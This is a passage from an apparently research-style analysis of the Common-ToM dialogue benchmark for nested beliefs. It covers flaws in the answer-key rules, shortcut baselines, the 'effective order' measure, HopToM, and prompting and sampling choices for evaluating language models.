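Soubki and colleagues explain the first- and second-order rules in the body of their paper and give the code for all three orders in an appendix. In the version below, X is the first believer in the chain and Y is the other speaker.

```
fits(level, belief):
    yes if the level and the belief match
        (certainly = CT+, possibly = PS, certainly not = CT-)
    yes if the level is "possibly" and the belief is CT+
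    otherwise no

FIRST ORDER: X believes it
    answer fits(level, X's belief)

SECOND ORDER: X believes that Y believes it
    if the level is "certainly" or "possibly":
        yes if X's common ground is JA or IN
            and fits(level, X's belief)
    if the level is "certainly not":
        yes if X's common ground is RT
            and Y's belief is CT-
    otherwise no

THIRD ORDER: X believes that Y believes that X believes it
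    if the level is "certainly" or "possibly":
        same as second order
    if the level is "certainly not":
        yes if X's common ground is RT or NA
            and X's belief is CT-
    otherwise no
```

The first-order rule just compares the question with the speaker's belief label. If the label is NB, the answer is "no" at all three levels.

In the deeper rules, a common-ground label of JA or IN for A is enough to show that A attributes the belief to B. The rules then use A's own label to determine how strong the attributed belief is. The second-order rule for "certainly not" instead checks that the proposition is marked RT for A and that B's label shows B is certain it is false.

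The answer to any question these conditions don't cover is "no". But common ground is only one way to find out what someone believes. Barney learned what Fred believed by seeing Betty's message in Fred's inbox, which these rules can't capture. So a "no" in the answer key may mean that the speaker lacks the nested belief, or only that the labels don't establish it.

The number of "yes" answers varies a lot with the labels. If both speakers are certain of something and share it, 12 of the 18 answers are "yes", because "yes" is correct for both "certainly" and "possibly" at every order. If both think it only possible, or both reject it as false, six answers are "yes".

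### Whether "possibly" includes "certainly"

If A is certain that Mary is coming to dinner, then under the answer key, A also believes that it is possibly true. This is logically sound, because A can't be certain of something and also rule it out. But people often use "possibly" to suggest "not certainly". When a speaker chooses the weaker of two words, listeners tend to infer that the stronger one doesn't apply, which linguists call a scalar inference. Ozturk and Papafragou (2015) give the example "The toy may be under the sofa", which implies that it isn't certain the toy is there.

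The inference is fairly strong for words of this kind. In *A Link Between Local Enrichment and Scalar Diversity*, Sun, Tian and Breheny (2018) had English speakers read a statement by an invented character and rate from 0 to 100 how far they could infer that the character didn't believe a stronger version. The average rating was 64 for modal words, the class that includes "possibly" and "certainly". It was 76 for quantifiers such as "some", which suggests "not all", and 35 for adjectives such as "intelligent", which might suggest "not brilliant".

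Those participants read plain statements, whereas Common-ToM puts "possibly" inside a question about somebody's belief, where the inference may be weaker. Another of Sun and colleagues' experiments suggests that the strength of the inference inside a larger sentence depends on the word. Forty people rated how natural they found sentences like "The water is hot so not warm", which makes sense only if "warm" means "warm but not hot". Average ratings for the word pairs ran from 1.1 to 5.2 on a 7-point scale. Some weak words evidently keep their "and no more" meaning in such sentences while others hardly do, but the experiment didn't include yes-or-no questions about nested beliefs.

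Common-ToM also uses "possible" in two senses. An annotator has to choose one belief label, so PS in effect means "possible but not certain", but "possibly" in the questions covers both PS and CT+.

Going by the published label counts, about 1,100 questions are labelled "yes" only because someone who is certain also counts as believing "possibly". These make up 15% of all the questions and a third of the "yes" answers. A respondent who consistently took "possibly" to mean "possibly but not certainly" could score no more than about 85%, even if they understood both speakers perfectly.

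The logical reading seems worth keeping, but the wording should make it explicit, for example with "at least possibly true". For existing results, researchers can score the answers under both readings without running the model again. They can also look for respondents who answer "yes" to "certainly" and "no" to "possibly" about the same chain of believers. A respondent who does this regularly is probably using the everyday meaning of "possibly" and may have understood the conversation.

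### The smoking call, question by question

At turn 116, when A asks the question, A's belief label is NB, B's is CT-, and the common ground is NA for both. At turn 117, when B has answered, both beliefs are CT- and the common ground is RT for both. The rules produce these answers for the proposition "B is now not smoking", where "A → B" stands for "A believes that B believes":

| Chain of believers | 116: certainly | 116: possibly | 116: certainly not | 117: certainly | 117: possibly | 117: certainly not |
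|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | no | no | no | no | yes |
| B | no | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| A → B | no | no | no | no | no | yes |
| B → A | no | no | no | no | no | yes |
| A → B → A | no | no | no | no | no | yes |
| B → A → B | no | no | yes | no | no | yes |

At turn 117, both speakers know that B smokes, and each knows that the other knows. The correct answer is therefore "yes" to all six "certainly not" questions and "no" to the other twelve.

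The answers at turn 116 are correct. A has no belief either way, so A's three first-order answers are "no". B knows the truth, so B's answer for "certainly not" is "yes". All six second-order answers are "no" because the common ground is still NA, and the second-order rule never gives a "yes" for NA.

The last row is not. According to the key, B believes that A believes that B is certain the proposition is false, which means B thinks A already knows that B smokes. But A has only just asked, and B hasn't answered.

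The mistake arises because the printed third-order rule accepts NA as well as RT when the level is "certainly not". B's common ground is NA and B's own belief is CT-, so the rule gives a "yes". Markowska and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about the same kind of moment in the Reilly exchange. They say that while the question is open, A isn't yet aware of B's belief, and B knows this. The key also has a "no" for whether A believes that B is certain. Together, the two answers mean that B is mistaken about what A knows, even though A's question has just made A's ignorance obvious.

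The clause is sometimes right. If A says "Mary is certainly not coming" and B hasn't responded yet, the common ground may still be NA, but A can reasonably think that B knows what A believes, because A has just said it. The label NA can cover both someone who has stated a belief and someone who hasn't yet replied to a question about it. In the published counts, the clause produces 18 "yes" answers, and the labels alone don't show how many of them are for people who had already stated their belief.

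The same gap produces wrong "no" answers. In the Reilly exchange, B hears the phrasing that led to A's PS label, so B presumably believes that A thinks the proposition is possible. But the second-order rule gives "no" because the proposition isn't in B's common ground. The common ground is NA for both speakers at 46 query points, and the rules give "no" for all 276 second-order questions at those points.

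### When one speaker is surer than the other

Suppose A says "Mary is coming to dinner" and B replies "Maybe." A is certain (CT+), B thinks it possible (PS), and the annotators record the proposition as newly added to the common ground for both. Markowska and colleagues specify that the common ground holds the weaker of the two beliefs, so A and B share only the belief that Mary might be coming.

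The answer rules instead take the strength of the belief from the first believer in the chain. The table compares the answers from the printed rules, the answers from a version that follows the corpus and uses the weaker belief, and the answers a listener would probably give. All four questions are about being certain that Mary is coming.

| Question | Printed rules | Weaker belief | Likely answer |
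|---|---|---|---|
| Does A believe that B is certain? | yes | no | no |
| Does B believe that A is certain? | no | no | yes |
| Does A believe that B believes that A is certain? | yes | no | yes |
| Does B believe that A believes that B is certain? | no | no | no |

The third-order rule gives a "yes" that doesn't follow from the common ground, which contains only "possibly". The answer is probably still right, because A stated flatly that Mary is coming and B was listening. The first believer in a third-order chain is also the last, so it makes sense to look at A's own label when the question is about A's certainty.

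The second-order rule is harder to defend. B has just said "Maybe", yet according to the answer key, A believes that B is certain, only because A is. B also fails to notice A's certainty, only because B is less sure. Under this rule, each speaker attributes their own state of mind to the other. Children who fail the Sally-Anne task make much the same mistake. A model would get marks for making it here and lose them for keeping the two speakers' states of mind separate.

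Readers can't see the problem from the body of the paper, which explains only that the second-order answer works as in the first-order case and doesn't specify whose belief to use. For "certainly not", the code does use the other speaker's belief, and a comment beside that line points this out. Perhaps nobody thought to make the same change for the two positive levels.

The published counts include 13 query points where one speaker is certain of the proposition, the other thinks it possible, and the proposition has just entered the common ground for both. At each point, two of the second-order answers are probably the wrong way round, for a total of 26.

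Switching to the weaker belief would not improve the answers much. It also changes 26 answers, but it corrects only the 13 in which the surer speaker wrongly counts the other as certain. The other 13 are third-order answers that it changes from "yes" to "no", and "yes" was probably right. The weaker belief describes well what the two people agree on, but each of them usually knows more about the other than that.

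### Open disagreement

Suppose B answers "No, she isn't" and A sticks to the original claim. A is certain that Mary is coming, B is certain that she isn't, and each knows that the other disagrees. The annotators mark the proposition as rejected for both.

When B rejects a proposition that A has asserted, the rules correctly give a "yes" to whether A believes that B is certain it is false. But they wrongly give a "no" to whether B believes that A is certain it is true, even though A has said so and B has argued the point. This happens because a second-order "yes" at the "certainly" or "possibly" level requires the proposition to be in the common ground, and a rejected proposition never is. The third-order answers have the same fault, since A surely believes that B knows what A thinks.

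At four query points, the speakers hold opposite beliefs about a proposition marked as rejected for both. At another six, the difference is milder, such as when one speaker thinks the proposition is possible and the other is certain it is false. At these ten points, 30 answers are "no" where "yes" seems more likely. These are less clear-cut than the smoking question, because a speaker might think their objection had changed the other person's mind, and the labels wouldn't record that belief.

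### How much of the test this affects

The three problems involve 74 answers (18, 26 and 30), or 1% of the test, so they would barely change overall accuracy. They matter more for the all-correct rate, because one bad answer in the key makes the result for a whole group unreliable. The 74 answers are spread over 41 query points, 13% of the 319 that appear to have a full set of 18 questions. A respondent who understood the calls perfectly could fail most of those groups.

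The released answers may not contain all of these errors. Applying the printed rules to the published label counts gives 2,271 "yes" answers outside the sampled group. Soubki and colleagues report 3,336 in total, which leaves 1,065 for the sampled group, or 65% of its questions. That is close to the two-thirds expected under the rules, but it would be just as close without the NA clause, so the totals can't show whether that clause was used. Anyone reusing the test can check, because the *Common-ToM* code repository (Soubki, Murzaku and colleagues, 2024) has both the script that generates the questions and the finished question files. This is worth checking because researchers still use *Common-ToM* as a point of comparison. *DialToM* (2026), a benchmark built on human conversations, includes it in a table of existing tests.

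### A repair

All three problems arise because the rules derive nested beliefs from common ground, when people on a phone call also learn what the other believes by hearing them say it. A better rule would look at the last believer in the chain, called Z here, and check whether Z's view is out in the open:

```
SECOND AND THIRD ORDER
    if the proposition is JA or IN for both speakers,
    or RT for both:
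        answer fits(level, Z's belief)
    if it is NA for both:
        yes if Z has already expressed the belief
            and fits(level, Z's belief)
        otherwise no
    if the speakers' common ground differs in any other way:
        ask an annotator
```

At turn 116, B hasn't yet told A anything about smoking, so the answer to the faulty third-order question becomes "no". The rule also gives the likely answer to all four questions about Mary, and under it B can recognise A's belief when A and B disagree.

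The second condition needs a new label for whether each speaker has expressed the belief yet. Annotators would have to add it at only 46 query points. Anyone who can't add the label could delete NA from the third-order rule, which would fix the smoking question but might introduce errors where a speaker had just announced a belief.

The final condition applies to only two query points. At one of them, A is certain of a proposition and thinks it is already common ground, while B is certain it is false and has rejected it. Under the printed rule, A believes that B is certain the proposition is true. This answer is sensible because A is wrong about B, and using B's own label would leave out that mistake.

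A drawback of this fix is that once both speakers have made their views clear, the answer to a nested question is always the same as the first-order answer about the last believer in the chain. A model could therefore get it right without working through the layers in between.

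## Checking that a deeper question needs deeper reasoning

After B says "No. I am smoking", A is certain that "B is now not smoking" is untrue, so the correct answer to the first-order question about A's certainty is yes. The correct answer to the second- and third-order versions is also yes. A respondent who ignores the nesting and works out only what A thinks will therefore get all three questions right. If most of a test is like this, a high score on its third-order questions is weak evidence of third-order reasoning.

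Shortcuts like this have already misled researchers about people. Earlier studies had concluded that most adults could follow four or five levels of nested mental states. Wilson, Hruby and colleagues (2023), in *Is Recursive "Mindreading" Really an Exception to Limitations on Recursive Thinking?*, took a nine-level true-or-false question from one of those studies and shortened it in 16 ways by dropping levels from either end of the chain. The answer stayed the same in 14 cases. They then wrote new stories in which the characters' beliefs differed more, so that most ways of shortening a five-level question led to a wrong answer. People got 80% of the five-level questions right on the old stories and 17% on the new ones, where chance was 14%.

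One of the new stories was hardly longer than the old ones, which suggests that the new stories weren't simply harder to read. They were also solvable, since accuracy in a second experiment reached 45% when Wilson and colleagues offered a £10 bonus, told people to take their time and led them up to the question one level at a time, compared with 15% without that help.

### How often the nesting matters in Common-ToM

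The published label counts show how many of Common-ToM's questions have this problem. The order makes no difference when both speakers hold the same belief and the proposition has the same status for both. JA and IN count as the same status here because the answer rules treat them alike.

| Both speakers' belief | Both speakers' common ground | Questions | "Certainly", all orders | "Possibly", all orders | "Certainly not", all orders |
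|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT+ | JA or IN | 3,144 | yes | yes | no |
| CT- | RT | 1,746 | no | no | yes |
| PS | JA or IN | 1,188 | no | yes | no |

These rows cover 6,078 of the 7,374 questions (82.4%). The other 1,296 questions come from 72 query points, mostly moments when the proposition is still open or the speakers disagree.

Even at those 72 points, the nested answers usually match the first-order ones. A respondent could judge every first-order belief correctly but treat each nested question as if it were only about the first person named, answering "Does B believe it?" when asked "Does B believe that A believes it?" Under the printed rules, this respondent would get only 217 answers wrong in the whole dataset and score 97.1%. One who considered only the last person named would score 96.8%.

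Repairing the answer key as suggested above wouldn't solve this, because at most 48 of the 319 complete query points could then be used to detect a respondent who considered only the last believer.

Third-order questions add especially little. At "certainly" and "possibly", their answers always match the second-order answers for the same first believer. At "certainly not", the answers differ 35 times, out of roughly 2,450 third-order questions in total. Eighteen of those differences come from the doubtful rule that produced the wrong answer about smoking at turn 116.

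The questions are still useful, because a respondent has to work out from the conversation that B smokes. Friends on the phone agree about most things, and a test built from real calls should reflect that. But even if scores fall as the order rises, that doesn't show that the deeper questions need deeper reasoning, because a longer question is harder to read even when its answer is the same.

### What a respondent can score without the conversation

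The simplest baseline gives the same answer every time. Always answering "no" scores 54.1% on the test call. Soubki and colleagues use a weaker baseline, which answers at random but says "yes" 45% of the time, as often as "yes" is correct in the training questions. Its expected score is

0.45 × 0.459 + 0.55 × 0.541 = 0.504

where 0.459 and 0.541 are the shares of "yes" and "no" answers in the test. Using 54.1% as the floor takes nearly four points off every model's lead.

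A slightly cleverer rule is to answer "yes" whenever the question contains the word "possibly" and "no" otherwise. This works because "yes" is the correct answer to a "possibly" question for both PS and CT+. Based on the label counts, the rule would be right about 64.5% of the time across the whole dataset, without using the conversation, the proposition or the speakers' names. Its accuracy on the test call alone might be higher or lower, since the published counts combine all four calls. The best score on that call by a language model answering the questions directly was 64.0%, and a model could have reached most of that score by responding only to the word "possibly".

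### Counting the events behind a question

You and colleagues propose a measure called effective order, which is the number of distinct events needed to settle the successive layers of a nested-belief question. Suppose three things happen to a cake:

| Event | What happens | Who knows about it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Betty puts the cake in the fridge | Fred and Barney watch together |
| 2 | Barney moves it to the cupboard | Fred sees this through the window, but Barney doesn't notice Fred |
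| 3 | Barney goes home and Fred moves it to the oven | Only Fred |

The question is where Fred thinks Barney thinks Fred thinks the cake is. To find its effective order, build the chain up one person at a time and look for the latest event that settles each version:

- Fred thinks the cake is in the oven, because of event 3.
- Fred thinks Barney thinks it is in the cupboard, because of event 2.
- Fred thinks Barney thinks Fred thinks it is in the fridge, because of event 1. As far as Barney knows, Fred missed the second move.

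Each of the three layers depends on a different event, so the effective order is three. If Fred and Barney had watched all three events together, every layer would depend on event 3, and the effective order would be one. The right answer would then be "the oven", however many times "thinks" appeared in the question.

In general, let q be a chain of k believers, x the thing they have beliefs about, and s_j the latest event that settles the first j layers. The effective order is

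r(q, x) = |{s_1, s_2, …, s_k}| ≤ k

A question has full effective order when r = k.

An event settles the first layer if it changes the first person's own belief. Whether it settles deeper layers depends on who knew about whose access to the event. Event 2 has a one-way link from Fred to Barney, because Fred knows what Barney did but Barney doesn't know that Fred knows. The event can therefore settle what Fred thinks Barney thinks, but not what Barney thinks Fred thinks.

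An earlier measure of difficulty, from *A Notion of Complexity for Theory of Mind via Discrete World Models* (2024), counts the states a solver has to track. It takes the number of states for the object in question and adds a discounted count for every other object. A question about a cake that moved ten times in front of everyone would score high on this measure but have an effective order of one. The amount to track is a real source of difficulty, but measuring it doesn't show whether the nesting matters.

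### Most higher-order questions in three story tests are shallower than they look

You et al. applied their measure to three tests whose stories come from computer programs. They took the events from the programs' logs, so the audit didn't depend on the published answers. The table shows the results at each test's highest order.

| Test | Highest order | Questions audited | Mean effective order | Full effective order |
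|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 2 | 1,998 | 1.36 | 36.2% |
| ExploreToM | 2 | 3,298 | 1.07 | 6.6% |
| Hi-ToM | 4 | 120 | 2.07 | 2.5% |

Only three of Hi-ToM's 120 fourth-order questions need four distinct events, and 89 need at most two. For 85.0% of the 120, the correct answer matches either the answer to a shorter version of the question or the object's actual final location. Avoiding the published answers was also sensible, because every Hi-ToM question appears twice, in two prompt formats, and for 138 of the 600 questions the two copies have different "correct" answers.

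Layers collapse for three reasons. In Hi-ToM, 54% of the lost layers collapse because the extra person saw the same event as the others. In another 33%, people saw different things, but nothing that happened in between affected the object. In the remaining 13%, one statement settles several layers at once. In ExploreToM, the second reason accounts for 2,881 of the 3,080 questions that need fewer layers of reasoning than they appear to.

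The same weakness appears in the handwritten test by Street and colleagues, on which GPT-4 outscored adults at the highest level. The test has no event logs, so You and colleagues used a language model to identify the event behind each layer. No statement above the test's third published level had full effective order. In 10 of the 21 true statements with at least three nested beliefs, the story states the nested mental state outright, so the respondent only has to find that sentence.

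Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, show what can happen when a model trains on such questions. They rewarded a model with 7 billion parameters for correct answers to Hi-ToM questions of the first three orders, then tested it on all four:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, reasoning step by step | 65.8% | 48.3% | 29.2% | 34.2% |
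| After training on orders one to three | 73.3% | 77.5% | 86.7% | 94.2% |

The trained model did best on fourth-order questions, which it had never seen in training. Sarangi and Salam conclude that it had learned patterns in the story templates, because a model that worked through the beliefs should find deeper questions harder. Its score on OpenToM, a different set of stories, hardly changed (59.2% before training and 59.9% after). The model may well have relied on the overlap between fourth-order answers and simpler ones, but their experiment doesn't identify which pattern it used.

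### How HopToM certifies its questions

HopToM is You and colleagues' own test. They decide who will know what, and which questions to ask, before anyone writes the story. A question is certified only if a different event determines each layer. The team checked every certified question by hand against its list of events.

The test has ten basic plots, based on situations such as being present but not paying attention, watching in secret, passing on wrong information by accident, and learning late that someone else already knew. Each plot has ten variants with different names, settings and objects, and each variant is written as both a story and a dialogue script. That makes 200 texts, each with five certified questions (orders one to five) and four controls (orders two to five). The questions are open-ended, so a respondent can't work backwards from a list of options.

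The controls use the same nested wording as the certified questions but allow a shortcut. Of the 400 story controls, 350 have at least one layer that shares its event with another layer. The other 50 have full effective order, but their answer happens to match the answer to a simpler question. Comparing controls with certified questions of the same order shows how much a respondent gains from shortcuts. Human participants, for example, got 41.7% of fourth-order controls right but only 6.7% of fourth-order certified questions.

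Certification doesn't rule out lucky answers. If Fred had put the cake back in the fridge at event 3, three separate events would still settle the three layers, but "the fridge" would also be the answer to the first-order question. Some certified questions have this kind of shortcut, and two open-weight models got 64% and 56% of them right, compared with about 10% of those without one. You and colleagues therefore recommend checking separately for matching answers. They also point out that a question's effective order doesn't establish the minimum reasoning needed to answer it correctly.

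In certified questions, the innermost layer also depends on the earliest event, and each layer further out depends on a later one. The team varied the events' positions and put other developments between them, but an early location can still be a good guess. They suspect this is why two models did slightly better at fifth order than at fourth.

HopToM leaves out two things that Common-ToM relies on: degrees of certainty, and beliefs that people infer from indirect cues, such as A's phrasing in the Reilly exchange.

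### Adapting the measure to common-ground labels

The rule for the cake would classify every question about a phone call as shallow. Both speakers hear every turn, so the latest turn about a proposition would determine the answer at every layer of belief. For a call, the relevant event must be the turn at which someone forms a belief or gives evidence of one.

The record also needs a way to show that someone has no belief yet, like A when asking about smoking. The four belief labels would work here in place of locations and would also add degrees of certainty.

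With these changes, the chain "B believes that A believes that B believes" has an effective order of two at both query points in the smoking call. At turn 116, B's own belief dates from before the call, while A's question settles both what B thinks A believes and what B thinks A thinks B believes. At turn 117, B's own belief is still the old one, and B's reply settles the other two layers. But the answer to "certainly not" at turn 117 is "yes" at every order, so ignoring the nesting still gives the right answer, and comparing the answers matters at least as much in a test like this as counting the events.

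The existing labels also can't show that a question needs more than two separate events. For each speaker, they mark when a belief changed and when that speaker's common ground changed. The belief label can show when the first layer of a nested belief changed, but the single common-ground label has to cover all the deeper layers. Showing that a third-order question needs three separate events would require labels for the higher-order beliefs.

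### Patterns that only a machine would notice

A test can also give away its answers through word choice or other patterns that a human reader would not notice. *Machine Theory of Mind Needs Machine Validation* (Soubki and Rambow, 2025) surveyed 16 studies that measured theory of mind in language models. Almost all had checked their material for problems that a person could see. Fewer than half had checked for patterns that only a machine might exploit, and only six had analysed the finished dataset for them.

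Some studies checked that their deeper questions needed deeper reasoning, but the five that reported better-than-human results did not. One of those five had no human scores, so Soubki and Rambow had to guess how people would have done.

To test their suspicion, they trained three small language models (BERT, GPT-2 and Flan-T5-base) on four of the datasets. These models have at most 250 million parameters each, so they should struggle with any task that needs careful reasoning about other people's beliefs.

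| Dataset | Did its study find models above people? | Average accuracy of the small trained models |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleToM | probably (no human scores) | 96.6% to 100%, depending on the question type |
| BigToM | yes | 92.8% with initial beliefs stated, 96.7% without |
| FANToM | no | 65.8% on yes-or-no questions, 49.3% on multiple choice |
| Common-ToM | no | 61.3% |

The near-perfect scores suggest that SimpleToM and BigToM are either easy or full of exploitable patterns. Soubki and Rambow chose the four datasets partly because large models had done poorly on some and well on others, so the contrast is less surprising than it would be in a random sample. The small model also learns a dataset's patterns by training on it, while a zero-shot model gets no such training. High scores after training therefore show that the patterns exist, but they don't show that larger models used them.

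A low score doesn't show that a dataset is free of exploitable patterns either, as Soubki and Rambow acknowledge. BERT and GPT-2 each scored about 58% on Common-ToM, less than the "possibly" rule would score across the whole dataset. They seem not to have learned a pattern that is easy to see in the table of labels.

Other researchers have looked for patterns more directly. Soubki and Rambow credit only one study in the survey, *OpenToM* (2024), with both finding and correcting shortcuts. Its team searched the story drafts for phrases that shared too many words with the questions or gave away the answer, and revised 17.8% of the drafts. *ToMATO* (2025) flags words that appear in correct answer options significantly more or less often than expected by chance.

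The same count would be worth running on Common-ToM's propositions. The annotators added an "A asks B" proposition for every question in a call, so a model could learn, for example, to treat anything that starts that way as certainly true.

*Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025) found that models trained simply to give the right answers often did as well as models trained by reinforcement learning, or better, without being trained to write out their reasoning. The paper suggests that current tests may not require a model to simulate anyone's mental states. That may be right, but a model may still reason without writing its reasoning down.

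Questions can also be hard for reasons that have little to do with beliefs. In *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o turn each story or conversation into a list of events, and a program then tracked who had seen or heard what. GPT-4o scored 80.0% on FANToM when it could consult the program's record and 74.7% when it had only the list of events. People scored 87.5%. Yi and colleagues conclude that tests like FANToM mainly measure how well a model reads a story and keeps track of events.

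Some difficulty with beliefs remains, since 27 of the 40 wrong answers they inspected on two other tests came from faulty reasoning about a correct record. A record of who heard what would be useless for a two-person phone call. The nearest equivalent for Common-ToM would be to give a model the correct belief and common-ground labels and see whether it still gets the nested questions wrong.

### A checklist

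Anyone building or reusing a dialogue test of nested beliefs can run these checks before drawing conclusions about depth:

1. Give the same answer to every question, then try the best single answer for each certainty level. For Common-ToM, the first scores 54.1% on the test call and the second about 64.5% on the whole dataset.
2. Train a small model on the questions and answers alone, without the conversations, and test it on a call it hasn't seen. Whatever it scores above the constant answer must come from the wording of the questions.
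3. Remove the dialogue from the prompt and ask the model under test the same questions. This measures how much it can guess from general knowledge, such as that B sleeps.
4. Answer every nested question with the correct first-order answer, once for the first believer in the chain and once for the last. On Common-ToM this scores 97.1% and 96.8%.
5. Group the questions that share a query point, a certainty level and a first believer, and report a separate score for the groups in which the three orders don't all have the same answer. Common-ToM has 126 such groups among 1,914 complete ones. The respondent who scored 97.1% by ignoring the nesting would get only 14% of the nested questions in these groups right. Some of the groups include the doubtful answers described earlier, but 126 is few enough to check by hand.

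## Putting the questions to a model

Soubki and colleagues used the same prompt format for every question they put to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Mistral-7B-Instruct. It starts with a fixed instruction to be "a cautious assistant" and to answer yes or no "without providing any additional information". It then gives the turn at the query point, with the five turns before it and the five after it, and ends with a single question. They set the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, to 1.0, so a model can answer the same question differently on another try.

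### How much of the call to show

For the smoking question at turn 116, the eleven turns run from 111 to 121 and include turn 117, where B says "No. I am smoking." The correct answer is that A has no belief yet, so the model has to ignore a line it has just read.

The wording makes this harder, because every question begins "At the time indicated" but the printed prompt doesn't indicate a time. The same 18 questions appear at turns 116 and 117, and the dialogue in the two prompts differs only by one turn at each end, so the model would have to guess that the question is about the middle turn. Under the printed answer key, four of the 18 answers change between these turns. A model that gives the same answers both times because it can't tell the turns apart will get at least four of the 36 questions wrong, however well it understands the call. The code may add a marker that the paper leaves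 out, which is worth checking before rerunning the test.

An evaluator can end the dialogue at the query point so that later turns don't give away the answer. This measures what someone listening live could work out. But the annotators needed B's reply at turn 117 to label B's belief at turn 116, so a model without that reply can only guess. An evaluator who cuts the dialogue would have to drop such questions or ask annotators to relabel the shortened text.

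Another option is to keep the later turns, number them all, and ask about the moment after turn 116 and before turn 117. The model can use B's reply as evidence of what B already knew, but must not assume that A has heard it. This option fits the existing answer key best, because the annotators also read the later turns. It also resembles a false-belief task, since the model has information that A lacks. But some wrong answers will come from mixing up what happened before and after that moment, rather than from confusion about beliefs.

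Showing the model the whole call, with the same marker, gives it background that eleven turns may leave out. In 1,530 of Common-ToM's questions (21%), both speakers treat the proposition as already in the common ground, and the evidence for that may come much earlier in the call. But the whole call also includes more later turns that the model has to ignore, and the score will depend partly on how well the model finds things in a long text.

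The marked version seems best for the main run, with the cut version as a check on questions about a speaker who is waiting for a reply. If a model's answers reflect A's ignorance when the dialogue stops at turn 116 but not when it continues, the later turns probably caused the error.

### One question at a time or all 18 together

*QSTN* (2025), a software framework for giving questionnaires to language models, lets an evaluator ask each question in a new conversation, ask them one after another in the same conversation, or put them all in one message. The Common-ToM prompt contains one question.

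In a shared conversation, the model can see its earlier answers, and these affect the later ones. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, measured this in 22 open-weight models with up to 73 billion parameters. The experiment placed a "yes" or "no" in the model's side of the conversation, as its answer to a question such as "Is chess a sport?", and then asked a different question about chess. The two versions of each conversation differed in exactly one token (a word or fragment of a word), so any change in the second answer had to come from the first. The effect for a pair of questions is

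κ = ℓ(first answer "yes") − ℓ(first answer "no")

where ℓ is the logarithm of the probability of "yes" to the second question divided by the probability of "no". If κ is positive, the first answer pulls the second the same way. Across 3,600 pairs of questions, some earlier answers pulled the next one towards them and others pushed it away. In one model, changing only the system prompt reversed how the model used its earlier answer.

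These models answered without reasoning first, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with nested beliefs. But in Common-ToM, a model that wrongly answers that A knows about the smoking might go on to answer that B believes A knows, because the first answer is in its context. The 18 answers could then agree with each other without reflecting any stable interpretation of the call.

Asking the questions in a shared conversation can also help the model. If they always run from first order to third, they lead the model up one level at a time, which was part of the help that Wilson and colleagues gave people in their second experiment. *QSTN* mentions evidence that asking several questions together can improve performance on some classification tasks. Asking them together also takes less computing. For these reasons, a shared version is worth running as a separate experiment, with the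 questions in a new random order each time.

For the main run, it is safer to ask each question in a fresh conversation, so that earlier questions can't affect later answers. Shuffling the questions is still worthwhile, because if the provider has an outage or updates the model halfway through, the problem won't affect only the third-order questions.

### Why one sample isn't enough

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering each of the 18 questions at a query point correctly, and its errors are independent. It will get all 18 right only 15% of the time, because 0.9^18 ≈ 0.15. If the evaluator instead asks each question five times and takes the majority answer, the chance of a correct answer rises to 99.1% per question, and the chance of getting all 18 right rises to 86%. An evaluator who takes only one sample could therefore easily mistake noise for inconsistency.

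Setting the temperature to 0 also removes most of the noise. But it hides the difference between a model that strongly favors one answer and one that is almost evenly split. Many reasoning models don't let users change the setting, as de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) point out in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*.

Repeated samples don't make the test larger. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) made 1.35 million requests about 20 moral dilemmas, but based its margins of error on the number of dilemmas. For Common-ToM, the margins should likewise depend on the number of propositions.

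### Letting the model reason first

Soubki and colleagues also tried chain-of thought prompting by adding "let's think step by step" after the question. The 2023 models they tested did 1.3% worse on average. This isn't much evidence against reasoning, because all the prompts kept the same instruction, so the models apparently had to think step by step while giving no additional information.

Developers now train many models to reason before they answer. De Haan and colleagues tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini, and ran Claude with and without its thinking mode. They used several established psychological tests and a new set of modified false-belief stories. They gave each response zero, one or two points, with credit for the explanation as well as the answer, and rescaled the averages to run from 0 to 1.

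On the standard Sally-Anne stories, every model scored 1.00 except Grok 3 mini, which scored 0.67 at second order. Claude scored 1.00 on the Imposing Memory Task with thinking and 0.92 without. The gap was wider on the modified stories, where it averaged 0.71 with thinking and 0.50 without over 14 questions. In one modified story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, labels it himself and then reads "nike shoes" on the label. Without thinking, Claude answered that Jake believed there were shoes inside, then changed its answer when the researchers asked why.

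No model got full marks on any of four questions about objects in plain view. In one story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase while Adu is out. The flower is visible when Adu comes back, but Claude called this a "classic false belief task" and said Adu would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues think the models fail because they can't picture the scene. Perhaps Claude recognised the kind of story and gave the usual answer.

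They also analysed other researchers' benchmark scores, because running the benchmarks themselves would have cost too much. The table shows some of these scores, for models that are now old. ParaphrasedToMi is a reworded version of ToMi. The FANToM column shows how often a model got every question in a set right.

| Model | Reasoning model? | ParaphrasedToMi, false beliefs | ParaphrasedToMi, true beliefs | FANToM, all correct |
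|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | no | 38.5% | 80.5% | 11.1% |
| Llama 3.3 | no | 44.5% | 70.0% | 0.0% |
| o1-preview | yes | 100.0% | 36.0% | 44.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | yes | 77.0% | 59.5% | 37.9% |
| o3-mini, low effort | yes | 62.5% | 65.5% | 0.0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | yes | 99.5% | 28.5% | 1.9% |

Of these tests, FANToM is the closest to the problem of later turns, because some characters never hear parts of its conversations. The larger reasoning models did much better on it than GPT-4o, but o3-mini did not.

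Judging by their true-belief scores, o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort seem to have answered too often as if a character were mistaken. A model with that tendency would do well at turn 116, when A doesn't know about the smoking, and badly at turn 117, when A does. More effort doesn't always make this worse, since the full o1 model's true-belief score rose from 37.0% at low effort to 49.0% at high effort.

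De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already find, and doesn't give them a new ability. That fits the Jake example, but the evidence is thin. The psychological tests contain few stories, the follow-up questions differed between models, and the researchers say they can't quantify the effect.

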